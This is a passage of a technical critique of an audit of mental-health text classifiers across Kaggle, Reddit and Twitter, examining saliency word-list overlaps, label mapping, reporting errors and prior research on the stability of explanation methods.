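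Pall and Yadav report in their abstract that 14 of 16 model–class pairs have zero overlap, but they don't mention there that this figure covers only Kaggle and Twitter. Across all three platform comparisons, 24 of 48 overlaps are zero. The word lists share 2.5% of their entries between Kaggle and Twitter, 6% between Kaggle and Reddit, and 13% between Reddit and Twitter.

The audit's random baseline of 0.0001 assumes that any of the 50,265 entries in RoBERTa's vocabulary could appear in a list. With a more realistic pool of 500 words, random lists would share a total of about three words across 16 comparisons. The four words shared by Kaggle and Twitter would then be close to chance, but the 21 shared by Reddit and Twitter would be far above it.

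The table also limits how many words could matter on all three sources. In 14 of the 16 pairs, the Kaggle and Twitter lists share no words, so no word can be on all three lists. For example, RoBERTa's anxiety list for Reddit shares three words with Kaggle's and two with Twitter's. These must be five different words, so half of the Reddit list also appears on exactly one of the other two lists.

Only two of the four models share any important words between Kaggle and Twitter, and only for the normal class. No model shares a depression word, although depression is about twice as common as the normal class on Kaggle and makes up 30% of the tweets. These results count against Pall and Yadav's suggestion that the normal class gives a steadier signal because it is more common.

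### Why Reddit and Twitter are the closest pair

The Reddit and Twitter lists share twice as many words as the Kaggle and Reddit lists, which platform differences alone don't obviously explain. The pattern doesn't come from one unusual model or class, since Reddit and Twitter share more words in nine of the 16 rows and fewer in only two. These rows aren't independent evidence, though, because the models share training data and their explanations probably cover the same texts.

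The most likely reason is that the Reddit and Twitter datasets are similar. Both contain short, everyday messages with emotion labels, and Pall and Yadav converted those labels in nearly the same way. The Kaggle texts are much longer and have mental-health labels. A comment or tweet can easily include a word such as *sad* or *angry*, but a description of symptoms over several months needs more space.

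A top-10 list also contains ten words even if none of them has much influence. Suppose a classifier learned to recognise depression from words such as *medication* and *diagnosed*. If a set of short comments lacks those words, others fill the list, and they may be common words that change the output only slightly. The lists for two sets of short, informal texts would probably share some of these common words. Pall and Yadav describe the top words on Reddit and Twitter as mostly "platform-specific conversational vocabulary", but some of that vocabulary must be common to both, since 14 of the 16 pairs of lists share at least one word.

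Earlier training on emotions doesn't explain the pattern well. Emotion-DistilRoBERTa, which had apparently been trained on both datasets, has only two important words in common between Reddit and Twitter. BERT, which had been trained on neither, has five, and RoBERTa has seven.

Reddit and Twitter make the best comparison in the audit for testing whether important words stay the same across platforms. Both are actual platforms, their texts are of similar length, and the models did not learn the four classes from either dataset. Their lists of the ten most important words share an average of 1.3 words, which is low but five times the overlap between Kaggle and Twitter that the abstract emphasizes.

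### Whether overlap follows accuracy

The anxiety class on Reddit gives little support for using low overlap in a class's top words as a warning that the classifier does badly on that class.

| Model | AUC for anxiety on Reddit | Words shared with Kaggle |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.693 | 0 |
| RoBERTa | 0.686 | 3 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.705 | 0 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0 |

RoBERTa has the highest overlap in important words between Kaggle and Reddit in the audit and the lowest AUC of the four models. The AUCs differ by much less than their margins of error (for BERT, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.647 to 0.739), so the models performed about equally well whether the two platforms shared three important words or none.

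The 16 model–class pairs on Reddit, taken together, give a similar result. The eight with at least one shared word have an average AUC of 0.681, against 0.654 for the eight with none. The correlation between AUC and the number of shared words is about 0.24, which chance could easily produce with 16 pairs. On Twitter, the highest AUC for any class is Emotion-DistilRoBERTa's 0.714 for anxiety, and its list of most important words for that class has no word in common with the Kaggle list.

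Comparing whole models doesn't show that higher overlap goes with higher accuracy either. GoEmotions-RoBERTa has the best average AUC on Reddit (0.703) and two shared words, while RoBERTa has the worst (0.637) and four. Overlap and accuracy both fall further on Twitter than on Reddit, but this compares only two datasets, which differ in many other ways.

This is a weak test of whether word overlap and AUC are related. Half the overlaps are zero and most of the others represent one word, so the overlaps vary little. The AUC values are also averages over five training runs, whereas the overlaps come from one run. A relationship could therefore exist without showing up here. The figures do show that a classifier can keep some ability to recognise a class when none of its top ten words carry over to another platform.

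### The search for clinical words

To see what kind of words had changed, Pall and Yadav compared the top ten words with 45 terms from clinical lexicons and the symptom descriptions in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Between 0% and 30% of the top words matched on Kaggle, and none matched on Reddit or Twitter. They present this as a loss of clinical signal.

The best Kaggle lists contained three clinical terms and the worst contained none, so some lists had no clinical words to lose. RoBERTa's list for stress on Kaggle included *weighted*, *stressed* and *care*, which Pall and Yadav call partly clinical, though only *stressed* is obviously connected to the class.

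The Reddit lists would also be unlikely to contain many symptom terms, because the comments were labelled by emotion. Demszky and colleagues found which words were unusually common in comments with each emotion. For anger, the top five were *hate*, *angry*, *dare* and two swear words. For annoyance they included *annoying*, *stupid* and *dumb*, and for disappointment *disappointing* and *unfortunately*. The audit puts angry and annoyed comments in the stress class and disappointed ones in the depression class. A classifier that recognised these classes perfectly on Reddit would probably rely on swear words and complaints, and so would score close to 0% on the clinical check.

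Nervousness is the emotion with the most clinical vocabulary, since *anxiety* and *anxious* are both among its top five words. But *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) found only 85 nervous comments among the 36,308 single-label comments in GoEmotions' training data. At that rate, at most about half of random samples of 200 comments would contain one. Most of the audit's anxiety class on Reddit must therefore consist of fear comments, whose typical words are *scared*, *afraid* and *scary*.

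### Other differences between the three sources

Kaggle hosts datasets, so people don't post there about their lives as they do on Reddit. Baselight's *Unlocking Mental Health Patterns through Statements*, which reproduces the corpus description, lists nine older datasets as the sources of the Kaggle texts. They include two collections of Reddit posts, one of tweets, chatbot conversations, and a dataset about students. The comparison between Kaggle and Reddit therefore partly compares Reddit posts with other Reddit posts. This makes it hard to attribute the low overlap to a change of platform, or to accept Pall and Yadav's description of the models as trained on a single platform.

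Merging the nine datasets could also have created problems. If most stress texts came from one dataset and most normal texts from another, a model could tell the classes apart by the datasets' formatting or topics. That would help explain why the AUC was above 0.98 on Kaggle but results were poor elsewhere. The description also lists seven categories, including suicidal, bipolar and personality disorder, while the audit has four. Pall and Yadav don't explain whether they dropped the other three or merged them into the remaining classes, which would affect what a "depression" word means.

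The labels may matter even more. In the audit, a Reddit comment that calls a film disappointing counts as depression, and an insult during an argument about football counts as stress, while the Kaggle texts are labeled with mental-health conditions. The word lists may therefore differ because the same class name refers to different things. The two emotion datasets were also labeled differently. At least three annotators read each Reddit comment, and Demszky and colleagues found that annotators agreed least about grief and nervousness, which feed into the depression and anxiety classes. The Hugging Face entry lists the tweets' labels as machine-generated.

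Text length is another problem. The models read only the first 64 tokens of a text, which cuts off the end of 59.2% of the Kaggle test texts but none of the Reddit comments. Words after the cut can't enter the Kaggle list. Even so, in a random sample of 200 Kaggle texts, the shortened texts alone would contain more than 7,500 tokens, compared with about 2,700 words in the Reddit sample and 3,800 in the Twitter sample. The Kaggle sample therefore has far more words that could reach the top ten without appearing in the other samples.

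The Reddit comments are short because Demszky and colleagues selected comments of 3 to 30 tokens, so their length isn't typical of Reddit either. They also removed subreddits with a lot of offensive language, reduced the share of the most popular ones, and replaced people's names and religious terms with placeholders. They wanted a balanced dataset for studying emotions, and theirs covers 482 subreddits. But a service that looks for signs of depression on Reddit would have to handle long posts in support forums, which might share more words with the Kaggle corpus than these comments do.

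Depression makes up 56.6% of the Kaggle texts but only 6.6% of the Reddit comments. If 200 texts from each source reflect those proportions, the Kaggle list for depression is based on about 113 texts and the Reddit list on about 13. At an average of 13.5 words per comment, the Reddit depression sample would total only about 175 words.

### How Pall and Yadav respond

Pall and Yadav acknowledge that anger is not the same as stress and that fear covers more than anxiety. They respond mainly by repeating the evaluation with different groupings of the labels. One grouping has only two classes, normal and any mental-health condition, and another merges anxiety and stress into one class, distress. AUC falls by a similar amount under every grouping, so they conclude that the failure comes from the change of platform and not from the labels.

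In this check, groupings C and D have effectively the same definition (normal, depression and distress), but their results differ. The results for D match those for the two-class grouping in all eight cases, so the two-class results seem to appear twice. This matters because the reply on the validity of the labels relies on D. Using C instead would leave the conclusion about AUC much the same, with drops of 30–37% on Reddit and 38–39% on Twitter.

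A more serious problem is that merging classes doesn't change what the original labels mean. The disappointed film-goer still counts as depressed in the three-class version and as having a mental-health condition in the two-class version. If emotion labels are a poor substitute for mental-health labels, they remain so under all four groupings. Pall and Yadav partly accept this, writing that separating the two causes would require people to label Reddit and Twitter posts for clinical signs.

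They also ran this check on AUC alone and didn't recompute the word lists after merging anxiety and stress into distress, so the result can't show whether the overlaps would stay near zero with different labels. Merging the classes might well have changed the overlap. For instance, a word that was important for stress on Kaggle and for anxiety on Twitter doesn't count as shared for either class, but it could appear on both platforms' lists for distress.

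The auditors argue that the gap in text length supports their interpretation because long personal accounts and short comments are different forms of communication. This is partly fair, since a classifier trained on one may fail on the other, whatever the cause. But the difference in length here comes largely from how people assembled the datasets, so it is weak evidence of what would happen with Reddit posts as long as the training texts. The auditors also adjusted their fairness measure for differences in class shares and found that large gaps remained, but they did not make a similar adjustment to the word lists.

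The audit warns that gradient saliency may vary from seed to seed and may not reflect how a model decides, a weakness that researchers can test for by randomizing the model's weights. It therefore describes the overlaps only as "consistent with" instability and recommends repeating the work with Shapley values or integrated gradients.

The audit also notes that all the models fail in similar ways despite their different designs. This makes a fault in one model an unlikely explanation. The cause could still be in the data, since every model used the same Kaggle corpus and the same converted labels. Three of the four models also belong to the RoBERTa family, so they are more alike than they might seem.

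### What the paper leaves unclear

Pall and Yadav give a clear formula for gradient saliency but don't fully explain how they turn the scores into word lists. They write that they "aggregated" the scores by word type, which could mean adding or averaging them. They mention no minimum count, no rule for joining the pieces of a split word and no removal of common words such as *the*. Their public code repository should show the aggregation method, but the paper should state it too, because averaging tends to lower the overlap between lists and adding tends to raise it.

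It is also unclear how Pall and Yadav got word lists for four classes from 200 texts per platform. They may have grouped the texts by true label, in which case some classes had very few. If they grouped them by predicted class, some had even fewer. They report that RoBERTa predicts anxiety on Reddit at 0.109 times the rate on Kaggle, and stress at 0.098 times. If its predictions on Kaggle roughly match the true class shares, as its 94% accuracy suggests, it assigns about 0.8% of Reddit comments to anxiety and 0.7% to stress. A random sample of 200 would then contain one or two comments for each of these two classes, and the top ten words for each would come from roughly 20 words.

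A third possibility is that the audit computed the gradient for every class on all 200 texts. This would give each list enough text but make the lists for different classes hard to tell apart. The four probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. If a model is choosing only between normal and depression for a post, anything that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. Gradient saliency ignores the sign, so every word in the post gets the same score for both classes. The 16 rows of the table would contain far fewer than 16 separate results.

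The models' high confidence adds to the uncertainty. On Twitter, RoBERTa was right 46% of the time, but its average confidence was about 97%, judging from its calibration error. Since confident predictions have tiny gradients, a few posts it was unsure about could determine much of each list, even if all 200 posts were used.

Pall and Yadav state in their methods section that all their main tables show averages over five random seeds, but in their limitations section they state that they computed the overlaps for only one seed, 42. The reported values support the second statement, because every overlap in the table is exactly 0, 0.053, 0.111 or 0.176, the values for zero to three shared words. Averages over five runs would almost certainly include some values in between, such as 0.021 for two runs with one shared word and three with none. The paper's conclusion is therefore too strong where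 it describes all five parts of the audit as showing failures across five seeds. These results don't show how much the word lists would change in a second run.

The caption to a supplementary figure contains a smaller mistake. It describes GoEmotions-RoBERTa's stress words on the three sources as completely disjoint, but the table shows one word shared by Kaggle and Reddit and another shared by Reddit and Twitter. Only the Kaggle and Twitter lists have no words in common.

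Pall and Yadav describe their 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets as test partitions, but both sets are larger than the standard ones. The standard GoEmotions test set has 5,427 comments, according to *Expansion Quantization Network* (2024), and TensorFlow lists 2,000 tweets in the standard test set for the Twitter data. Pall and Yadav may have made their own splits, in which case the test data could include texts already used to train the two models other than BERT and RoBERTa. After further training on only 286 tweets, Emotion-DistilRoBERTa reached an AUC of 0.961 on Twitter, while the other models reached 0.770 to 0.822. Pall and Yadav urge caution about the 0.961 figure because the sample is small, but earlier training on the same tweets would explain it better.

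The audit also reports a macro-F1 score of 0.266 for a classifier that labels every tweet as normal. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four classes. This classifier scores zero on three of them, so its average can't exceed 0.25, and with 43.6% normal tweets it should be about 0.15. The error understates how far the audit's own models, which score 0.284 to 0.317 on Twitter, exceed this simple baseline.

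## How much rankings change when the platform stays the same

A low overlap between two platforms is evidence of a platform effect only if two samples from the same platform overlap more. Suppose a classifier's ten most important words for anxiety on Reddit and on Twitter have two words in common, an overlap of 0.11. If lists from two separate samples of Reddit posts share eight words (0.67), moving to Twitter makes a large difference. If they also share only two, the low overlap between Reddit and Twitter is no evidence that the platform matters.

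The relevant baseline depends on what differs between the two lists. In Pall and Yadav's audit, the same trained model produced both lists, so differences between training runs can't have lowered the overlap. They only affect whether retraining the model would give a similar overlap. But the two lists came from different posts, and a new sample of posts can change a list even on the same platform.

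Most of the experiments below compare two explanations of a single text, so their scores aren't directly comparable with an overlap between class-level lists. Chance agreement is higher within one text, as noted earlier. Combining many texts also tends to cancel out errors that differ from text to text, but not errors common to all of them, such as one model's strong response to punctuation. The only class-level results here come from Rönnqvist and colleagues' work on web texts.

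### Retraining with a different seed

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) measured how much a text's most important tokens change between two nearly identical classifiers. Each classifier had a pretrained encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and a head, the final layers that turn the encoder's output into class probabilities. They trained each classifier twice, with different random starting values for the head. The texts were financial headlines, sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews and short biographies. They compared only the texts for which both versions gave the same prediction, which made up 88% to 98% of the total.

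The table gives the Jaccard overlap (in percent) between the top 25% of tokens, averaged over four datasets and four encoders. SmoothGrad is a variant of gradient saliency that averages gradients over several noisy copies of the input. The untrained copy has the same encoder as the trained model but random weights in its head.

| Method | Two trained models | Trained model and untrained copy | Cases in which the two overlaps differ by 10 points or less |
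|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68 | 69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 | 0 of 16 |

Every average in the table is well above the overlap expected by chance, which is about 14%. Two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would share 1/16 of the text and together cover 7/16 of it, giving an overlap of 1/7. An overlap of 68% means about four in five of the top tokens are the same, and 56% means about seven in ten.

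The overlap varies much more between individual texts. Two models both classified a sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but their top six tokens had only *at* and *yarn* in common, an overlap of 20% (two of ten distinct tokens). One model's list also included *substance* and *coloring*, while the other's included *heart* and *suspense*. For another positive sentence, the two models had the same top tokens.

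These figures probably understate the variation between separately trained models. Both versions started from the same pretrained encoder, and training changed either none of its layers or only the last two. Models can diverge more when training changes all their layers.

### What the saliency result means

With gradient saliency, a trained model shares as many top tokens with an untrained copy as with another trained model. The untrained copy has learned nothing about the classes, and its accuracy on the biographies is at most 3%. The top tokens must therefore depend largely on the encoder and the text.

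The chain rule shows how this can happen. The gradient for token *i* is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial E_i} = J_i^{\top} h$$

where $J_i$ describes how the encoder's output changes with the token's embedding, and $h$ describes how the class probability changes with the encoder's output. The head affects only $h$, which is the same for every token in a text. If the encoder responds much more strongly to some tokens than to others, those tokens can rank near the top with almost any head.

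The top words in a gradient saliency ranking therefore may not be the ones the classifier learned to associate with a class. Pall and Yadav used this method, so their low overlaps may partly reflect how pretrained encoders respond to comments and tweets, regardless of what the models learned about depression or anxiety. The encoder could also raise an overlap by responding strongly to the same common words on both platforms. Zafar and colleagues did not test classifiers that retrain the whole encoder, and their result may be weaker for those.

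SHAP distinguishes the trained model from the untrained copy much more clearly. Its average overlap of 29% falls to 25% without one case, RoBERTa on whole film reviews, where the overlap was 85%. The untrained copy's accuracy there was 51% on two equally common classes, and deleting nearly all the tokens rarely changed its prediction, so it probably gave the same answer for every review.

SHAP also did better in a deletion test on the trained models. For BERT on whole film reviews, deleting tokens in SHAP's order changed the prediction after an average of 10% of tokens, compared with 46% for saliency and 58% for a random order. However, SHAP's rankings for two trained models overlap by only 65%, so a method that responds to what the head has learned doesn't necessarily give stable rankings.

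### Context, class and task

Comparing two models gives only a rough idea of how much explanations vary. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 models on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the order of the training texts, the starting values of the head and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training.

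They explained single texts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output score backwards through the network until every token has a share. The method gives the same result each time for a fixed model and text. To measure agreement, they correlated each model's token scores with the average scores of the other models, then averaged these correlations. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and random explanations would score around 0. These correlations use all the tokens and can't be converted into Jaccard overlaps.

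Loncour and colleagues compared 100 models on one dataset of 10,000 ten-word sentences, where every sentence contained either *John* or *James*, depending on its class. The models agreed almost perfectly on how relevant each word was, since nearly all the relevance went to the name. Shuffling the words of each sentence before training reduced agreement slightly, although the models still classified every test sentence correctly.

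The class made a larger difference. When a random word replaced *James*, only the absence of *John* marked the second class, and agreement for that class fell to about 0.7. Relevance propagation can highlight only words that are present, so there was no obvious word for it to highlight. The normal class in mental-health data has a similar problem, because it is defined mainly by the absence of signs of a disorder. Its top words may therefore be less stable than those of other classes, even on the same platform.

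Stability differed most between tasks. Explanations were more stable for models that separated astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for models that separated French news articles from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the scientific fields have more distinctive vocabularies. That is plausible, but the tasks also differ in language, text length and pretrained model, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

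*Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 models, trained with different random seeds, on ten news and opinion excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens. All 100 models gave the same label for eight of the excerpts. Across all tokens, the average correlation between models in word importance was usually between 0.6 and 0.8 for news and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion.

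Retrained models agreed less on every excerpt when Bogaert and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring token in each explanation. Agreement rose as they included more tokens, and levelled off at about 20 tokens for opinion and 60 for news. Comparisons between platforms usually use 5 to 20 words, which is a disadvantage because retrained models agree least on short lists.

Tokens with nearly equal scores probably explain some of this. Rounding the scores to four levels raised agreement on the top token, as expected if many differences were small. But Bogaert and colleagues warn that rounding creates ties, which can raise correlations without any real gain in agreement.

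### Retraining on a different sample

The experiments on web texts come closest to a baseline for class-level lists, because they change both the training sample and the seed. The 2021 preprint and its successor, *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022), use the same 38,760 texts and the procedure described earlier, with small differences. In each of the 100 runs, the researchers trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, with a new random head on 67% of the texts. They computed integrated gradients for the other 33%, scaled the scores within each text so that their squares added up to 1, and selected the top 20 words of each correctly classified text. After the last run, they ranked each class's words by average score and removed those with a selection frequency (the share of runs in which a word was selected for the class) below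 60% in 2021 and 70% in 2022.

This filter changes the lists almost completely. Before filtering, the top ten words for informational descriptions, a class that includes research abstracts, were *lollies*, *verdant*, *especially*, *endorsing*, *forebears*, *equations*, *gerald*, *colin*, *indy* and *exaggerating*. *Colin* was selected in three of the 100 runs, and each of the others in one. The first word to pass the filter was *abstract*, which was selected in 98% of the runs but ranked 45th before filtering.

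Collecting 100 stable keywords for a class meant going down to rank 22,940 on average. This is a real example of the problem described earlier with ranking rare words by average score. Two unfiltered top-10 lists from separate runs might well share no words, even with the same corpus, type of model and explanation method.

Stability was much higher among the words that passed the filter. In the 2021 preprint, these words often recurred in more than 90% of the runs, as did 77 of the 105 words in the 2022 top-15 lists. Yet Rönnqvist and colleagues report an average selection frequency of 74% for the top 100 keywords, which is surprisingly close to the 70% minimum. The top 15 words in each class average about 92%, so the other 85 would have to average about 71%. The researchers may have counted a class with no keywords as zero, which would put the average for the remaining classes at about 85%.

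That class was spoken texts, for which no word passed the filter in either paper. It also had the worst predictions. Its F1 score in 2022 averaged 26%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs, and only about 195 spoken texts were available for explanation in each run. A poorly recognized class can therefore lack a stable word list even within one corpus.

A word can have a low selection frequency because it is rare, even when the models agree on it. It can be selected only if a text containing it is in the 33% set aside for explanation. If a word occurs in two texts of a class, the probability that at least one is set aside is 1 − 0.67², or 55%, so the word would usually fail the 70% filter even if every model relied on it heavily. With three texts, the probability is 70%. The filter therefore removes rare words as well as inconsistent ones, and the results don't show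 how much of the variation comes from the sample and how much from the seed.

### A rough baseline for class-level lists

Neither paper reports the Jaccard overlap between lists from different runs, but their published top-15 lists can be compared. The papers use the same corpus, pretrained model and explanation method, but their thresholds and some training settings differ. The results for six of the classes follow.

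| Class | Shared words out of 15 | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive discussion | 13 | 0.76 |
| How-to | 8 | 0.36 |
| Informational description | 8 | 0.36 |
| Narrative | 7 | 0.30 |
| Informational persuasion | 4 | 0.15 |
| Lyrical | 4 | 0.15 |
| **Average** | **7.3** | **0.35** |

Even after 100 runs and a stability filter, the lists share only about half their words. The lists can differ even when accuracy is high. Lyrical texts had the highest F1 score in both papers, but their lists share only *lyrics*, *poem*, *truth* and *finally*. Some of the differences are between closely related words, such as *tips* and *tip*, but many are not.

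In Pall and Yadav's audit, the Reddit and Twitter lists share 13% of their words, well below the 49% for the web lists. But the web lists come from far more text and 100 trained models, and they exclude words that recur in too few runs. Lists from one model and 200 posts would probably agree less, even if the posts came from the same platform, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the change of platform.

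Even perfect stability within a corpus doesn't show that a word will matter elsewhere, as *reddit* and *afp* illustrated earlier. *Reuters*, another news agency, was also a keyword for narrative texts in all 100 runs of the 2021 preprint. In 2022, *afp* and *reuters* both had selection frequencies of 98%, while *reddit* was no longer in the top 15. These high figures are less impressive than they look because any two training sets share about two-thirds of their texts, and all the texts come from one collection.

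### Using another explanation method

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) measures how far explanation methods disagree, using a model that sorts medical abstracts into five categories without training on examples of them. The model compares each abstract with written descriptions of the categories and chooses the category that fits best.

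They compared SHAP, LIME, occlusion and two methods that multiply a gradient by either the token's embedding or its attention weight. For each method, they took the 20 tokens with the largest absolute scores. The Jaccard overlap, averaged over all pairs of methods, was as follows.

| Category of abstract | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Neoplasms (cancers and other tumours) | 0.33 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.30 |
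| Cardiovascular diseases | 0.28 |
| Nervous system diseases | 0.24 |
| General pathological conditions | 0.17 |
| **All categories** | **0.27** |

An overlap of 0.27 means two methods share about 43% of their top words. The overlap between individual pairs of methods ranged from 0.036 (LIME and occlusion on the general abstract) to 0.529 (SHAP and LIME on the cardiovascular abstract). All five methods selected *metastatic* in the tumour abstract and *liver* in the digestive abstract, but they had no top word in common in the general abstract.

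Several of these values are impossible for two sets of 20 distinct words. The highest, 0.529, is 9/17, or 9 shared words out of 17 distinct words. The sizes of the two sets must then add up to 26, or 13 each if they are equal. Most likely, a word that occurred several times among the top 20 tokens was counted only once. The results are therefore not strictly top-20 overlaps, and the size of the sets probably varied between methods.

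Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues conclude that explanations agree more when the model classifies a category more accurately. The model recognized 86% of neoplasm abstracts but only 6% of general ones, and the general category had the lowest overlap. But each category's overlap comes from one abstract, chosen because the model classified it correctly and its vocabulary was clear. Another abstract from the same category might give a different result, so five texts can't establish a relationship between accuracy and agreement.

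Using the same method on both platforms keeps disagreement between methods from directly lowering the overlap, but another method might not find the same difference between them.

### Changing the wording of a text

People on different platforms may express the same thing in different words, so it matters how much an explanation changes when only the wording does. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) developed XAIFooler, a program that searches for small rewordings that change LIME's explanation but not the predicted class. It can replace about 10% of a text's words, or up to three words in a short text, but it cannot replace the most important words. In one example, it replaced *gets* with *becomes* and *regularly* with *consistently* in a patient's description of symptoms. The prediction, peptic ulcers, stayed the same, but *joint*, from "joint pain", fell from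 third to eleventh place in the explanation.

LIME's random sampling changes the explanation even when the text isn't reworded, so Burger and colleagues also reran LIME on unchanged texts. They used three classifiers and three datasets, and measured how many of the top words remained, looking at the top five, three or two depending on the texts' length.

| What changed | Top words kept, average | Range |
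|---|---|---|
| Nothing (LIME run again) | 85% | 76–93% |
| Random words replaced | 79% | 72–85% |
| Words chosen by XAIFooler replaced | 73% | 67–78% |

About 15% of the top words disappeared when LIME was rerun with nothing changed, compared with 27% after the rewording attack. More than half of the attack's apparent effect could therefore come from LIME's own variation. These figures are for single texts, where the share of words kept is higher than the corresponding Jaccard overlap. Keeping 73% of the words, for example, gives an overlap of roughly 0.57.

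LIME's apparent stability also depends on how many altered texts it samples. Burger and colleagues found that LIME looks much less stable with 500 samples per explanation, the number used in some earlier work, than with several thousand. Long texts generally need more samples than short ones, so a comparison of long Reddit posts with tweets could show a difference in stability that comes from the sampling rather than the classifier.

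### Encoders and decoder language models

All the classifiers in the audit are encoders, which read a whole text and pass the result to a classification head. A decoder language model generates text one token at a time, and can classify a post by answering a prompt that lists the possible labels. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations were much more stable for decoders than for encoders.

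The researchers, who work at the software company Workday, took 200 texts from each of three datasets: short film-review sentences, news items and full film reviews. They altered each text in 18 ways, by swapping or deleting letters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting or reordering words, or translating the text into German and back. With six models, this gave 64,800 cases. They used leave-one-out deletion to rank the words before and after each change. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top word changed.

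| Model | Type | Parameters | Flip rate | Top-5 Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Encoder | 110 million | 47.5% | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 125 million | 46.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Decoder | 7 billion | 14.7% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | Decoder | 8 billion | 15.0% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Decoder | 14 billion | 11.9% | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 | Decoder | 70 billion | 8.3% | 0.89 |

The average flip rate was 47.0% for encoders and 12.5% for decoders. Among the decoders, it was 14.9% for the two smallest models and 8.3% for the largest. Changes in the predicted class don't explain the difference between encoders and decoders. When Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the prediction stayed the same, the flip rate was still about 47% for both encoders and between 7.5% and 13.3% for the decoders.

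How often the top-ranked word changed depended on the type of edit. Deleting words changed it in 83% of cases for encoders and 20% for decoders, and reordering words changed it in 69% and 22%. Synonyms and translation changed it in only 2% to 3% of cases for both types of model. If these results carry over to social media, missing words in a tweet could change an encoder's top-ranked word more often than a careful paraphrase would.

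The comparison doesn't show that the decoder design is responsible, because the smallest decoder has 56 times as many parameters as the larger encoder. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and size. Both decoder families also date from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer models.

The scoring method could also make confident models look more stable than they are. If a model's probability for a label rounds to 1 whichever word is removed, every word gets a score of zero. The study breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word, which will often be the same before and after the change. Larger decoders may produce such ties more often, but the paper doesn't report how many occurred. Restricting the analysis to unchanged predictions doesn't solve this, because a very confident model rarely changes its prediction.

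The study measured flip rates and top-5 overlaps for single texts and did not build lists of the most important words for each class. It therefore can't show whether a decoder's most important words for anxiety would overlap more between Reddit and Twitter than an encoder's. The results are still a reason to measure the baseline separately for each model, because the same small changes to a text left the top word in place about half the time for BERT and more than 90% of the time for the largest Llama.

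## Whether explanations stay faithful outside the training domain

If a classifier responds to different words on Reddit and Twitter, faithful explanations must also differ between the two platforms. Low overlap between the most important words therefore doesn't by itself show that the explanations are inaccurate.

Some experiments reword a text without changing the predicted class, then blame the explanation method if the explanation changes. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) object in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that an unchanged class is weak evidence that the model still reaches it in the same way. With two classes, even a model that chose at random would repeat its prediction half the time. Comparisons between platforms provide even weaker evidence of unchanged reasoning, because the texts themselves are different. Finding out whether an explanation is inaccurate requires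 testing how the model behaves when the listed words are missing.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when someone removes the top-ranked tokens. Sufficiency is how well that probability holds up when only those tokens remain. If $R$ is the set of top-ranked tokens, $x_{\setminus R}$ the text without them and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class, then

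$$\mathrm{Comp} = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x_{\setminus R})\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Suff} = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid R)\big)$$

Higher is better for both. Researchers often rescale them by $p_0$, the probability that the model gives the same class for a blank input. As long as $R$ alone doesn't raise the probability above $p(\hat{y}\mid x)$ and removing $R$ doesn't either, the rescaled versions are

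$$\mathrm{NormComp} = \frac{p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x_{\setminus R})}{p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p_0} \qquad \mathrm{NormSuff} = \frac{p(\hat{y}\mid R) - p_0}{p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p_0}$$

In an invented example, the classifier labels the post *so anxious tonight, overthinking everything* as anxiety with a probability of 0.90, and the explanation selects *anxious* and *overthinking*. The probability is 0.40 without those two words, 0.75 with only those words, and 0.30 for a blank input. Comprehensiveness is 0.50, or 0.83 after rescaling (0.50/0.60). Sufficiency is 0.85, or 0.75 after rescaling (0.45/0.60). Removing *tonight* and *everything* instead lowers the probability only to 0.84, so that pair has a rescaled comprehensiveness of 0.10.

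Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give different results for the same explanation. If *anxious* and *overthinking* are each enough to produce the prediction, an explanation that selects only *anxious* has high sufficiency but low comprehensiveness, because *overthinking* keeps the probability high when *anxious* is removed.

### Reviews from other domains

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, applied both measures to BERT classifiers outside their training domain. They used two groups of three review collections. The first group had single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), full film reviews from IMDB, and Yelp reviews, all labelled positive or negative. The second had Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments, labelled positive, negative or neutral. They trained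 a classifier on each collection and tested it on all three in its group, which gave 12 pairs of a training collection (the source) and a different test collection (the target). As in Pall and Yadav's audit, the trained model stays fixed and only the texts change.

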